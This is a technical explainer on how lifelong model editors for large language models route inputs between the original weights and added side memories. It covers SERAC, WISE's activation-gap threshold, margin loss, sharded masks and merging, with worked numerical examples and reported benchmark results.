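# How lifelong model editors route inputs between main and side memories

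## What does a router between main and side memories have to decide?

A large language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers it uses to turn text into predictions. Some of that knowledge is wrong or goes out of date, and retraining the model for each correction takes a lot of computation. Model editing methods need less computation. They change a model's answer to a chosen question and try to leave everything else unchanged. In lifelong model editing, hundreds or thousands of corrections arrive over time, and each has to keep working after later ones are added. Some lifelong editors store the corrections in extra parameters, called the side memory, and leave the original weights, called the main memory, unchanged. These editors need a router, a rule that picks which memory to use for each input.

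*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical test case. The edit pairs the question "Which continent is Berkner Island in?" with the answer "South America". The island is actually in Antarctica, but the answer need not be true because the test is whether an editor can install it. After the edit, the model should say "South America" to that question and to "On which continent is Berkner Island located?", a rewording not used in the edit. The test case also includes an unrelated question about who gets the golden boot in a tie, which the model should answer exactly as it did before, even if the old answer was wrong.

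More formally, write f_0 for the original model and f_T for the model after T edits, where edit t pairs a question x_t with a target answer y_t. Each step takes the current model and one new pair and returns a new model. The requirement on f_T is:

f_T(x) = y_t if x lies in the scope of edit t, and f_T(x) = f_0(x) if x lies in the scope of no edit.

The hard part is deciding which inputs fall within an edit's scope. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the edit scope as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. This includes more than rewordings. An edit that makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister should also change the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" The right answer to that question is not the edit's own target, so the formula above is a simplification. Other inputs closely resemble the edit but fall outside its scope.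 An edit about the class of the USS Lawrence should not change the answer for the USS Sumner, though the two questions share nearly all their words.

### Why edits moved out of the original weights

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token position has a hidden state, a vector of thousands of numbers that encodes the token and what came before it. So for the Berkner Island question, a router can choose from a grid of vectors, one for each layer and position.

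Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Leaving out bias terms, Wang and colleagues write the feed-forward network as

FFN(f) = a · W_v, where a = σ(f · W_k).

Here f is the vector that comes out of the attention step, W_k is the first weight matrix, σ is a nonlinear function, and a holds the resulting neuron activations. W_v is the value matrix, which turns those activations into the layer's output. Many editors make their changes in this matrix. In LLaMA-2-7B, an open model that many of these tests use, it is 11,008 by 4,096, or about 45 million numbers.

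The early ones, such as ROME and MEMIT (both 2022), changed the original matrix directly, each new update landing on top of the last: W_n = W_(n−1) + ΔW_n. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) sets out the standard formula for ΔW_n, and its simplest version makes the trouble easy to see. Let k be the activations that the edited question produces, and v_old and v_new the layer's output for that question before and after the edit. For any other input, with activations a, the same update shifts the output by

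(a · k) / (k · k) × (v_new − v_old).

For the edited question, a equals k, so the fraction is 1 and the edit works as intended. For an unrelated question, the shift is zero only if a is at right angles to k. Otherwise a little of the edit leaks into the answer, and that question may be one that was edited earlier. Fuller versions of the formula use statistics of typical inputs to shrink the leak but do not remove it. *Norm Anchors* also shows that under repeated edits of this simplest kind, the squared size of the matrix grows exponentially with the number of edits.

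Wang and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B edited with ROME answered 85% of edited questions correctly after one edit and 1% after 1,000, while the share of unrelated answers left unchanged fell from 99% to 0%. The decline tends to come in two stages. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a slow loss of earlier edits and general ability, followed by an abrupt breakdown in which the model loses coherence and can no longer be edited.

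Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer an explanation for why repeated edits degrade a model. They split weight matrices into singular directions, which are independent input-output mappings ranked by strength, and found that the strongest few carry much of a model's general ability. They then used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, 100 at a time. Performance held for about ten rounds but had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth, when the strongest directions were nearly perpendicular to their original orientations. The timing alone is weak evidence that this rotation caused the collapse, but when the same group filtered out the part of each update that touched those directions, MEMIT stayed stable through 10,000 edits. The case against editing weights directly is therefore much weaker than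 it looked in 2024.

Side memories avoid the accumulation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning* that the original model never drifts under their editor, RECIPE, because edits are stored separately and applied only to relevant inputs. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) adds that with an external store, making edits one by one is equivalent to making them all at once, since either way they become entries in the same list.

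A side memory can be a copy of a value matrix, a table of vectors, or a set of LoRA blocks. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training relatively few parameters. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) describes using it for editing by freezing the original matrix W_0 and training only an added matrix ΔW. ΔW is the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. At rank 1, a block for the LLaMA-2-7B value matrix needs 15,104 numbers, while the full matrix needs 45 million. In *LadderEdit*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) stored each edit in its own LoRA block and found rank 1 sufficient for roughly 80% of 2,000 edits.

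### The decisions inside a router

Storing an edit is of little use if the model fails to consult it when it is relevant. LadderEdit tests only storage, in experiments of up to 50,000 edits, and supplies the block for the edit that each test question came from. A deployed model would have to find that block itself. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) call the failure of existing side-memory editors as edits accumulate "fundamentally a routing problem".

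Most routers fit a common template. The router gives each stored edit i a score s_i(x) for how well it matches the input x, then finds the edit with the highest score. If that score is above a threshold, the router uses that edit; otherwise, it uses the main memory.

A router may have to decide whether any edit applies to an input and, if so, which one. It makes the first decision by comparing the top score with a threshold, and the second by picking the edit with that score. Some editors need only the first decision. The basic form of WISE, for example, merges all its edits into one side matrix, so it has no edits to choose between. An editor with one LoRA block per edit needs both, and choosing the right block gets harder with every block it adds.

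The template does not specify how often the router runs. Chen and colleagues point out that GRACE, an editor with a table of stored vectors, searches its table again for each token it predicts, whereas RECIPE searches once per query. Fang and colleagues describe WISE as routing token by token too. Per-token routing takes more compute on long answers and can switch memories partway through one. Routing once per prompt avoids both problems, but the router cannot correct a wrong first choice.

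### Three errors and three metrics

The usual metrics follow the three kinds of question in the Berkner Island case. Let x′_t be a rewording of edited question x_t, let u_t be an unrelated question, and let 1[·] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then, summing over all T edits:

Reliability = (1/T) Σ 1[f_T(x_t) = y_t]

Generalization = (1/T) Σ 1[f_T(x′_t) = y_t]

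Locality = (1/T) Σ 1[f_T(u_t) = f_0(u_t)]

All the metrics are computed on the final model f_T, so an edit that worked when it was made but broke 500 edits later counts as a failure. Papers differ on what counts as a correct answer. Fang and colleagues, for instance, score the fraction of answer tokens the model gets right, which gives partial credit.

A router can go wrong in three ways, and they show up in different metrics.

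| Error | In the Berkner Island case | Metric that falls |
|---|---|---|
| Missed match | The reworded question goes to the main memory | Generalization (reliability, if the edited question itself is missed) |
| False match | The golden boot question goes to the side memory | Locality |
| Match to the wrong edit | The reworded question retrieves an edit about some other island | Generalization or reliability |

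Raising the threshold reduces false matches, which let unrelated questions into the side memory, but increases missed matches, which keep rewordings out. Moving the threshold does not correct a match to the wrong edit, and wrong matches become more likely as the store fills. In an early example, *VLKEB* (2024), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, reports that the editor SERAC "becomes confused" as edits accumulate, although it does not forget them. Reliability held steady in that test because the memory contained the exact test texts, so measuring reliability alone would not have revealed the problem.

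The metrics score answers, so they measure routing only indirectly. A missed match doesn't lower the score if the main memory already had the right answer. This is not rare, since the unedited LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.36 on the ZsRE questions that Wang and colleagues used. A false match doesn't lower the score either if the side memory happens to give the same output as the main one.

Scores also depend on the dataset. ZsRE consists of factual questions with target answers. Its rewordings come from back-translation (into another language and back), and its locality questions come from a separate collection and rarely resemble the edits. CounterFact has about 20,000 synthetic changes to individual facts. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built WikiBigEdit to be larger and closer to real use, with 506,035 question-answer pairs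 drawn from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. Each edit comes with a locality question that has a similar subject and relation but a different answer.

That last feature makes false matches much easier to trigger. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, Fang and colleagues' editor scored 0.99 for locality on ZsRE but 0.65 on WikiBigEdit. They attribute part of the drop to WikiBigEdit's less regular questions, but a near-perfect locality score on ZsRE is still weak evidence that a router can tell neighbouring facts apart.

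### SERAC: the decision as a separate classifier

SERAC, introduced by Mitchell and colleagues in 2022, is an early editor that makes the routing decision unusually explicit. It leaves the base model unchanged and adds a list of edits stored as text, a scope classifier, and a small second language model, the "counterfactual model", which answers as if a given edit were true. The classifier estimates the probability that an input falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the base model answers. Otherwise, the counterfactual model answers from the input and the highest-scoring edit.

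Mitchell and colleagues train the two added networks separately. The classifier learns from pairs of an edit and an input, labeled 1 if the input is in the edit's scope and 0 if it isn't. One version of the classifier turns the edit and the input into one vector each and scores them by squared distance. This needs less compute than the other version, which reads both texts together so it can compare them word by word.

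Because the classifier and the counterfactual model are separate, one can see which of them fails. On a hard set of questions that included logical consequences of the edits, the classifier recognised 98.5% of easy in-scope inputs but only 85.5% of hard ones. The counterfactual model, given the right edit, still answered 98.7% of the hard ones correctly, so most of the difficulty was in the routing. On a fact-checking task, the main problem was false matches, with the classifier correctly rejecting only 70.6% of hard out-of-scope claims. Many of those claims depend on quantities, and a single vector may not capture the difference between 105,000 deaths and 111,000. In a comparison using the same small language model for both forms of classifier, reading the edit and the input together cut the rate of unwanted changes on that task from 0.247 to 0.074.

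One baseline, which later editors resemble, stored the average hidden state of each edited question and returned the stored answer for any input that came close enough. With ten edits in memory, it succeeded on 94% of in-scope questions when they were plain rewordings and 52% when they included the harder kinds, compared with 99% and 91% for SERAC.

These tests applied at most 75 edits at once, so they provide little evidence about the lifelong setting. Wang and colleagues ran a SERAC-style editor called DEFER to 1,000 edits, where its reliability fell to 0.03. But DEFER fine-tunes its router and a one-layer replacement model jointly as the edits come in, which is quite different from training a classifier beforehand, so I would not judge SERAC's design by this result.

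SERAC needs a training set of example edits, with in-scope and out-of-scope inputs for each, before it can make its first correction. WISE and GRACE compute their routing scores from the activations of the model being edited, so they don't need a separate classifier.

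## How does WISE's activation gap separate edited from unedited questions?

WISE runs an input through both its main memory, which is an original value matrix, and its side memory, which is an edited copy of that matrix. The distance between the two outputs, called the activation gap, is the routing score. If the gap is large, the model continues with the side memory's output. Otherwise it continues with the main memory's.

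### From a copied matrix to a score

WISE edits one feed-forward layer late in the model (by default layer 27 in LLaMA-2-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31). It copies that layer's value matrix, W_v, and trains only the copy, W_v'. A given question therefore produces the same neuron activations a at this layer however many edits WISE has made, and only the copy's output for those activations changes.

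Write D = W_v' − W_v for the difference between the two matrices. The activation gap of an input x is then

Δ(x) = ||a · W_v' − a · W_v||₂ = ||a · D||₂,

where the double bars stand for the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Before the first edit the copy equals the original, D is zero, and every input scores 0.

Training on an edit makes D grow unevenly. Each row of the value matrix belongs to one neuron, and gradient descent changes a row in proportion to how active its neuron was on the training input. An edit about Berkner Island therefore mostly changes the rows of neurons that are active on the Berkner Island question. That question then gets a high score, as does a rewording that activates many of the same neurons. The golden boot question gets a low score if it activates mostly other neurons.

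### The margin loss and the threshold

Learning the answer doesn't guarantee a clean separation. The change that makes the model say "South America" could be small, or it could involve neurons that are active on almost any text. Wang and colleagues therefore train each edit on the sum of two losses:

L_edit = −log P(y_e | x_e) + L_a

The first term falls as the model gives the target answer y_e a higher probability. The second is a margin loss on the scores of the edited question x_e and an unrelated input x_i:

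L_a = max(0, Δ(x_i) − α) + max(0, β − Δ(x_e)) + max(0, γ − (Δ(x_e) − Δ(x_i)))

The published settings are α = 5, β = 20 and γ = 10. The loss is zero once the unrelated input scores at most 5, the edited question scores at least 20, and the two are at least 10 apart. Meeting the first two conditions already puts the scores at least 15 apart, so the third can affect the loss only while one of the first two is unmet.

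The loss requires unrelated inputs but includes no rewordings of the edited question. The closest substitute is data augmentation. The original model generates ten random sequences of ten tokens each, and WISE also trains on the edited question with these sequences in front of it. Without the prefixes, reliability after 1,000 edits was 0.15 lower and generalization was 0.17 lower. Because the two drops are so similar, the prefixes seem to strengthen edits in general more than they teach the model about rewording.

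WISE does not choose its threshold in advance. After each edit it computes the score of the edited question and keeps the smallest one so far:

ε = min over all edits t of Δ(x_t)

For a new input, the layer's output is a · W_v' if Δ(x) > ε and a · W_v otherwise. This basic form of WISE has a single side matrix and uses the same threshold ε for all edits.

Wang and colleagues credit the idea behind the score to an earlier editor called T-Patcher. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, froze the model and added one neuron, a "patch", to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake. For generated text, each wrong token counted as a mistake. If q is the vector entering the layer, the patch adds a_p · v_p to the layer's output, with

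a_p = Act(q · k_p + b_p).

Training fits the patch's key k_p, bias b_p and output vector v_p. One loss raises the patch's activation on the mistake. Another holds the activation on unrelated inputs below a threshold and keeps a margin between it and the activation on the mistake. As unrelated inputs, Huang and colleagues used a random sample of vectors from examples the model had already seen, and they penalised only the few that activated the patch most. WISE applies the same conditions to the change in a whole matrix, so its edits have no keys of their own.

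### A worked example

In a layer with three neurons and two output numbers, the rows of D after some training might be (6, 8), (0, 0) and (0, 1). Training has changed the first neuron's row a lot, the second's not at all and the third's slightly.

| Input | Activations a | a · D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edit | (2, 0, 1) | (12, 17) | 20.8 |
| Its rewording | (1.5, 0.5, 1) | (9, 13) | 15.8 |
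| Unrelated question | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.0 |
| Second edit | (1.3, 0, 1) | (7.8, 11.4) | 13.8 |

The unrelated question strongly activates the second neuron, but that neuron's row of D is zero, so the question scores only 1. It satisfies every condition in the margin loss when compared with the first edit.

With only the first edit in place, the threshold ε is 20.8. The rewording scores 15.8, so the router sends it to the main memory and the edit fails on it, even though the side memory would have changed its output in almost exactly the same direction as the edited question's, and by about three quarters as much.

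We now add the second edit, which scores 13.8, and leave D as it is for simplicity. The margin loss would still push this score towards 20, but training can stop before it gets there. The threshold drops to 13.8, so the first edit's rewording now passes, even though neither the first edit nor its rewording has changed. If training had brought the second edit's score up to 20, the rewording would still be missed.

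The lowest-scoring edit sets the threshold for all the edits. When every edit scores high, a reworded question must score almost as high as the edited questions to reach the side memory. A weak edit lowers the threshold enough for rewordings of the other edited questions to reach the side memory, and a very weak edit lowers the threshold enough for unrelated questions as well. In the example, an edit scoring 0.9 would be enough to send the unrelated question to the side memory.

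The threshold can also go out of date. WISE records an edit's score when it makes the edit, but later edits keep changing D. Suppose a third edit scored above 13.8 and halved the first row of D to (3, 4). The first edit's score would fall from 20.8 to 10.8 while ε stayed at 13.8, so the router would send even the original edited question to main memory.

### How the threshold works in practice

The tested system can't have used exactly the published rule. The weakest edit's score equals ε, so it is not greater than ε, and the rule, read strictly, sends that edit's own question to the main memory. This hardly matters with 1,000 edits, but with one edit, the edit can never work. Yet Wang and colleagues report a reliability of 0.98 and a generalization of 0.92 after a single edit on LLaMA-2-7B, far above the unedited model's 0.36. The effective threshold must have been below the score of the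 plain edited question, perhaps because the minimum includes the versions with random prefixes, some of which would score lower.

Another candidate is a scaling factor. *GONE* (2026), a paper on making models unlearn facts, used WISE for comparison and lists a setting called the "activation ratio", which does not appear in the original formulas. It was set to 0.5 and 0.7 for LLaMA-3-8B on two datasets and 0.75 for Mistral-7B. *GONE* does not define the ratio, but it presumably multiplies ε. If so, the threshold in the worked example would be 10.4, 14.6 or 15.6 with only the first edit in place, and the rewording at 15.8 would pass in every case. A factor like this makes sense because the margin loss leaves an empty band between 5 and 20, and the minimum over edits sits at the top of it. A threshold inside the band would let more rewordings pass without necessarily admitting unrelated questions.

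The other settings vary between papers too. *MEMOIR* (2025) reran WISE on LLaMA-2 and Mistral with the published α, β and γ and 70 training steps. For LLaMA-3-8B, *GONE* used α = 2, β = 15 and γ = 7.5 on one dataset and α = 3, β = 19 and γ = 10 on the other. For Mistral-7B, it used α = 2.5, β = 13.5 and γ = 7.

Such retuning is needed partly because the scores depend on how hard the editor trains each edit. *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (2025) combined WISE with a training method that overfits less, and reduced WISE's activation thresholds "by 0.6" to compensate. Presumably gentler training changes the copy less and so lowers the scores, even when the model has learned the edit just as well. A threshold or margin tuned for one training method is then wrong for another.

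The formula computes a score from one activation vector, but a twelve-token question produces twelve vectors at the edited layer. Wang and colleagues use a single score per query in their inference algorithm, but their formulas include no rule for combining the tokens. In the token-by-token version that Fang and colleagues describe, some tokens of a question can go through the side copy and others through the original.

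These versions can route the same question differently. Suppose the four tokens of a short rewording score 4, 4, 6 and 30, and the threshold is 13.8. Their average is 11, so a router that averages the scores uses the main memory for the whole question, while one that takes the highest score uses the side memory for all of it. A router that works token by token uses the side memory only for the last token. Two codebases that store the same edits could therefore generalize differently, so comparing their WISE results requires knowing which version each one uses.

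### What the scores look like on real prompts

Wang and colleagues plotted the activation gap for 1,000 ZsRE queries after WISE had made all the edits and merged them into one side matrix. Almost all the unrelated prompts scored below 10, while the edited questions and their rewordings, which were not used in training, mostly scored above the threshold ε. Because the scores were measured after editing ended, they also provide some evidence on whether thresholds become outdated. Later edits do not seem to have pulled many earlier ones below ε, at least over this number of edits.

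The separation is smaller than the margin loss is designed to produce. Scores for unrelated prompts were meant to stay under 5, but they reached about 10 on unseen ones. That is still well below 20, the target for edits.

The gap was smaller on longer texts. The same plot covers 600 queries from a hallucination dataset, in which each edit replaces an inaccurate sentence in a generated passage with the corresponding sentence from Wikipedia. Unrelated prompts scored up to about 20, the minimum that the loss sets for edits. Locality after 600 edits was 0.99 on LLaMA-2-7B but 0.93 on Mistral-7B. This dataset has no rewordings, so the evidence that WISE recognises them comes only from ZsRE, where they were produced by back-translation, which tends to keep the wording close to the original.

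Wang and colleagues describe the routing of rewordings as accurate but don't report what share fell below the threshold. The answer metrics allow a rough check. After 1,000 edits on LLaMA-2-7B, reliability was 0.77 and generalization 0.72. If the router had missed many rewordings while recognising the edited questions, the difference would be much bigger than five points. Most of the errors by then also occurred on the exact questions WISE had trained on.

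### Removing the margin loss

To see what the margin loss contributes, Wang and colleagues trained WISE with only the loss on the target answer, using LLaMA-2-7B and ZsRE.

| Edits | Reliability, with → without L_a | Generalization, with → without L_a | Locality, with → without L_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
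| 100 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 → 0.84 | 0.72 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 0.72 |

Without the loss, locality steadily worsens with more edits, as one would expect from the score. Each edit changes more of the copy, and nothing prevents those changes from affecting neurons that unrelated questions use, so the scores of unrelated questions tend to rise. Meanwhile, ε can only fall, because it is a minimum over a growing set, so more and more unrelated questions score above it.

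The gains in the other two columns are harder to explain. The margin loss may cause missed matches, or it may make the answers harder to learn, since the same weights have to produce the right answer, keep the edited question's score above 20, and keep the scores of unrelated inputs below 5. A change large enough to produce "South America" may leave the gap well short of 20, and the larger change needed to reach it uses more of the capacity of a matrix that a thousand edits share.

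The numbers fit the second explanation better. A stricter threshold should hurt rewordings more than edited questions, because the threshold comes from the edited questions' own scores. But at 1,000 edits, reliability and generalization differ by the same 0.07 with and without L_a, and generalization is five points below reliability in both cases. The failures that Wang and colleagues list also support the second explanation. Many are partly right answers, such as "Leez Shipbuilding" instead of "Lockheed Shipbuilding", which they attribute to edits that training had not fitted well enough. Missed matches are still possible, since an outdated threshold would affect edited and reworded questions alike. Counting how many inputs of each kind reached the side memory, with and without L_a, would show which explanation is right.

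Whether the margin loss is worth using depends on how often people ask about edited facts. The simple average of the three metrics is higher with the margin loss (0.83 versus 0.78), but it gives unrelated questions only a third of the weight, and in a deployed model they would probably make up nearly all the traffic. Suppose that 1 question in 100 concerns an edit and that the ZsRE rates hold. Over 10,000 questions, the margin loss would result in about 7 fewer correct answers on edited facts and prevent about 2,770 changes to unrelated answers. Not every changed answer is worse, but the difference is so large that removing the loss would make sense only for a system that handles almost only questions about edited facts.

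### Routing without stored keys

GRACE and T-Patcher both store a separate vector for each edit or mistake. WISE doesn't, though a trace of each edited question survives in its weights. To see this, suppose that each edit t takes one gradient step on one token, with learning rate η and activations a_t, and ignore the random masks that restrict which entries WISE trains. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The step changes the copy by −η times the outer product of a_t and g_t, the matrix whose entries are all the products of an entry of one with an entry of the other. After T edits,

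Δ(x) = η × ||Σ_t (a · a_t) g_t||₂.

The factor a · a_t measures how similar the new input's activations are to those of edit t, which is the kind of comparison used in a key lookup. Real training takes many steps over several tokens and includes unrelated inputs, so the sum has more terms of the same form.

WISE adds the terms together and then measures the sum, whereas a lookup picks the best match. An input that somewhat resembles several edits can therefore produce a large gap without being close to any of them, and contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel. The gap also grows with the length of a, so doubling all the activations doubles the gap even if the input is no more like an edit. The gap doesn't identify which edit produced it, though the basic form of WISE doesn't use that information.

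The matching region also has a different shape. In a lookup with a deferral radius, an input matches if it lies inside a ball around some key. In WISE, the inputs with Δ(x) ≤ ε form a region around zero, stretched along the directions that editing has not changed. Every input outside that region matches, so the matching region has no outer limit. An unfamiliar input that strongly activates heavily edited neurons goes to the side memory, no matter how little it has in common with any edited question.

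Unlike a distance to a key, the score equals the size of the change that the side memory would make to the layer's output. An input with a low score would change little anyway, so misrouting it does little damage in either direction. The most harmful errors are unrelated questions with high scores, since the side memory would alter those most. The margin loss penalises these cases, provided that the unrelated inputs used in training resemble the ones that users later send. But a question about another island is much closer to the Berkner Island edit than a random piece of text is, and nothing in the loss specifically lowers its score.

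Because WISE has no keys, its merged form adds the same overhead regardless of the number of edits. Wang and colleagues found that on LLaMA-2-7B it adds 0.64% to the parameters, about 4% to GPU memory and about 3% to inference time. A T-Patcher neuron at the same width would take 8,193 numbers for its key, output vector and bias. WISE's copied matrix has 45 million numbers, as many as about 5,500 such neurons, so WISE uses less space than one neuron per wrong token only when the edits involve more than about 5,500 wrong tokens.

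A drawback of WISE's routing is that a single edit is hard to inspect or undo, unlike in a table of keys, where an operator can look up an entry, change its radius or delete it. WISE's routing and answers depend on the same weights, so changing those weights to correct one edit shifts the scores of the rest. *REPAIR* (2025), a successor that keeps WISE's activation score and threshold, partly addresses this by checking each edit afterward and removing the faulty update from the side memory if the error rate on new samples exceeds a set limit.

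## What happens to routing when edits are split into shards?

WISE can merge a growing number of edits into one side matrix, so that the router only chooses between that matrix and the main memory, or it can keep several side matrices, so that the router also has to pick the right one. Either way, WISE first divides the edits into groups called shards and uses each shard to train its own randomly chosen subset of the side memory's parameters.

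### Training through random masks

Wang and colleagues introduce shards to control how densely edits fill the matrix. A few edits that can change all 45 million entries tend to overfit, while many edits to the same entries overwrite one another.

WISE makes k copies of the side matrix, one per shard. For each copy it draws a random mask M_i, a grid of zeros and ones the size of the matrix, in which a share ρ of the entries are ones. If g_i is the gradient for shard i and η the learning rate, each training step is

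W_i ← W_i − η (M_i ⊙ g_i),

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Entries with a zero in the mask keep their original values. WISE uses the masks only in training. *MEMOIR*, by contrast, gives each edit its own mask and, at inference, *MEMOIR* activates only the parameters that belong to the closest matching edit.

The published settings use two masks (k = 2), each covering a fraction ρ = 0.2 of the matrix, or about 9 million entries. An entry has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of being in both masks, so the masks share about 1.8 million entries. In general, a fraction ρ^k of the matrix is in all k masks.

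When Wang and colleagues varied the number of shards, k, and the fraction of the matrix that each shard's mask covers, ρ, the best combinations had ρ^k close to 0.03. They suggest that shared entries act as "anchors" that help the shards combine, but that too many of them create conflicts. However, ρ^k counts only the entries that all k masks share, while two shards can conflict wherever their own masks overlap, which is ρ² of the matrix for any k. A ρ^k of 0.03 therefore can't be a fixed limit on how much two shards may conflict. Keeping it at that value takes a ρ of about 0.17 with two shards, 0.31 with three and 0.50 with five, so the overlap between any two masks rises from 3% to 10% to 25%.

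Performance also seems to change little near the best settings. At 1,000 edits, the average over the three metrics was 0.84 with two shards and ρ = 0.30 (an overlap of 0.09), 0.83 with the default settings, and 0.82 with three shards and ρ = 0.33 (an overlap of 0.036).

Those results come from a test of whether overlap helps at all. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary random masks with masks that they forced to be disjoint, using 1,000 ZsRE edits on LLaMA-2-7B:

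| Shards, ρ | Reliability, disjoint → overlapping | Generalization, disjoint → overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.30 | 0.76 → 0.79 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| 2, 0.50 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.72 |
| 3, 0.33 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.68 → 0.71 |
| 5, 0.20 | 0.64 → 0.73 | 0.61 → 0.68 |

Locality was 1.00 throughout. Overlap helped in all but one comparison, and it helped most with five shards.

Disjoint masks do worse, even though no entry has two values to reconcile, because the shards still interfere in the layer's output. If two shards change the matrix by D_1 and D_2, merging them with disjoint masks shifts the output for an input with activations a by a · D_1 + a · D_2, and neither shard trained with the other's term present. Each mask is scattered over the whole matrix, so both shards change the rows of the same neurons. In the one-step approximation used earlier for the activation gap, a mask shrinks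 an edit's effect on its own question and its leak onto other questions by the same factor of about ρ, so the leak is as large relative to the edit as it was without the mask.

*REPAIR* proves that masking multiplies the expected inner product of two shards' gradients by ρ², or 0.04 at the default setting. This result describes conflict between the weight updates, and part of the reduction occurs because masking shortens the gradients. Their cosine similarity, which ignores length, falls only to about a fifth of its unmasked value.

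The extra term affects routing too, because the merged memory's activation gap is the length of a · D_1 + a · D_2. If an unrelated question scores 5 in each of two shards, which the margin loss allows, it can score as much as 10 after merging. This may partly explain why unrelated ZsRE prompts reached about 10 in the merged memory.

### How merging changes the size of an edit

WISE merges its shards with TIES, a method for combining several fine-tuned versions of a model. TIES works on the changes D_i = W_i − W_v and has three steps:

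1. Trim: set the smallest changes in each shard to zero.
2. Elect signs: for each entry, choose plus or minus according to which sign has the larger total across shards.
3. Average: take the mean of the nonzero changes that have the chosen sign, and ignore the rest.

WISE then adds the result to the original matrix. For a single entry that survives trimming, TIES and a plain average can give quite different results:

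| Change in shard 1 | Change in shard 2 | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

To compare merging methods, Wang and colleagues made 100 ZsRE edits, 50 in each of two copies. TIES averaged 0.87 across reliability, generalization and locality, and linear averaging 0.72. Locality was nearly equal, but TIES had higher reliability (0.85 against 0.63) and generalization (0.81 against 0.61). Using the sign step of TIES without trimming gave an average of 0.84. DARE, which deletes changes at random and scales up the rest, averaged 0.74, and combining it with TIES gave 0.71.

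Wang and colleagues conclude that linear averaging does badly because it ignores conflicts in the direction of the changes. The last row of the example suggests a simpler cause. With the default masks, the two shards together train 36% of the matrix, and 32% of the matrix belongs to only one of them. A plain average halves the changes to those entries, which are eight ninths of the trained entries. Opposite signs can occur only in the remaining ninth, where the shards overlap. If the test used masks like these, linear averaging mostly weakened the edits. It would also have cut an activation gap of 20 to roughly 10, perhaps low enough to send the edited question to the main memory. Doubling the linear average and rerunning the test would show how much of the loss comes from shrinking the changes.

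### One merged memory or several

WISE-Merge, the default, keeps merging new shards into a single side memory, so its router makes only a yes-or-no decision.

WISE-Retrieve merges the shards of one side memory when they are full, sets that memory aside, and starts again with a fresh copy of the original matrix. For a new question it computes the gap in every side memory and finds the largest:

i* = argmax_i ||a · D_i||₂

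The router then compares the gap in the chosen memory, i*, with the threshold ε, as usual. It selects a group of edits rather than a single edit, so the memory still has to produce the right answer from weights that hundreds of edits share.

The rule works only if gaps from separately trained memories are comparable. The memories all start as copies of the same matrix, receive the same activations and train with the same margins. But the margin loss only pushes the gap above 20 for edits and below 5 for unrelated text. It sets no upper limit for edits and doesn't constrain the gap that one memory's edits produce in another memory.

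Suppose the Berkner Island edit is in memory A, where its question scores 22. Memory B has many edits about other islands, and the same question scores 26 there. The router picks B, although both memories meet every condition of the margin loss. Scale alone can cause this error, because multiplying D_B by 1.3 multiplies every score in B by 1.3. The router therefore picks a memory with larger changes more often, even when it isn't a better match for the question.

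Dividing each memory's gap by the average score of its own edits would correct for scale, but it would not help where two memories both respond strongly to the same kind of question. Wang and colleagues, whose edits all came from ZsRE, suspect that some questions were similar enough to edits in several memories to produce large gaps in all of them.

Keeping more memories could also increase false matches, because each memory gives an unrelated question another chance to exceed the shared threshold ε. This problem did not appear in tests of up to 3,000 edits, where locality stayed at 1.00, but ZsRE's locality questions seldom resemble the edits.

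### Separating storage loss from routing loss

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of WISE-Retrieve with perfect routing in the 3,000-edit test on LLaMA-2-7B, supplying the correct memory for every question. Each cell gives the result at 2,000 edits, then at 3,000.

| Version | Reliability | Generalization | Average with locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISE-Merge | 0.66 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.56 | 0.76 → 0.71 |
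| WISE-Retrieve | 0.68 → 0.61 | 0.64 → 0.58 | 0.77 → 0.73 |
| WISE-Retrieve, perfect routing | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.72 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.82 |

Keeping separate memories gained only two points on the average with the real router, but eleven with perfect routing.

The perfect-routing score lets us separate storage errors from routing errors. At 3,000 edits, reliability with perfect routing was 0.75, so 25 points were lost even when the model used the correct memory. This storage loss includes edits that training never fitted well and edits that merging damaged within a memory. With the real router, reliability fell another 14 points. For reworded questions, storage loss was 30 points and routing loss was 12.

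Storage caused more of the errors, but routing loss grew faster. Between 2,000 and 3,000 edits, storage loss rose by 2 points on both the edited questions and their rewordings, while routing loss rose by 5 points on the edited questions and 4 on the rewordings. Two edit counts are weak evidence of a trend, but the result is consistent with routing getting harder when there are more memories to choose from.

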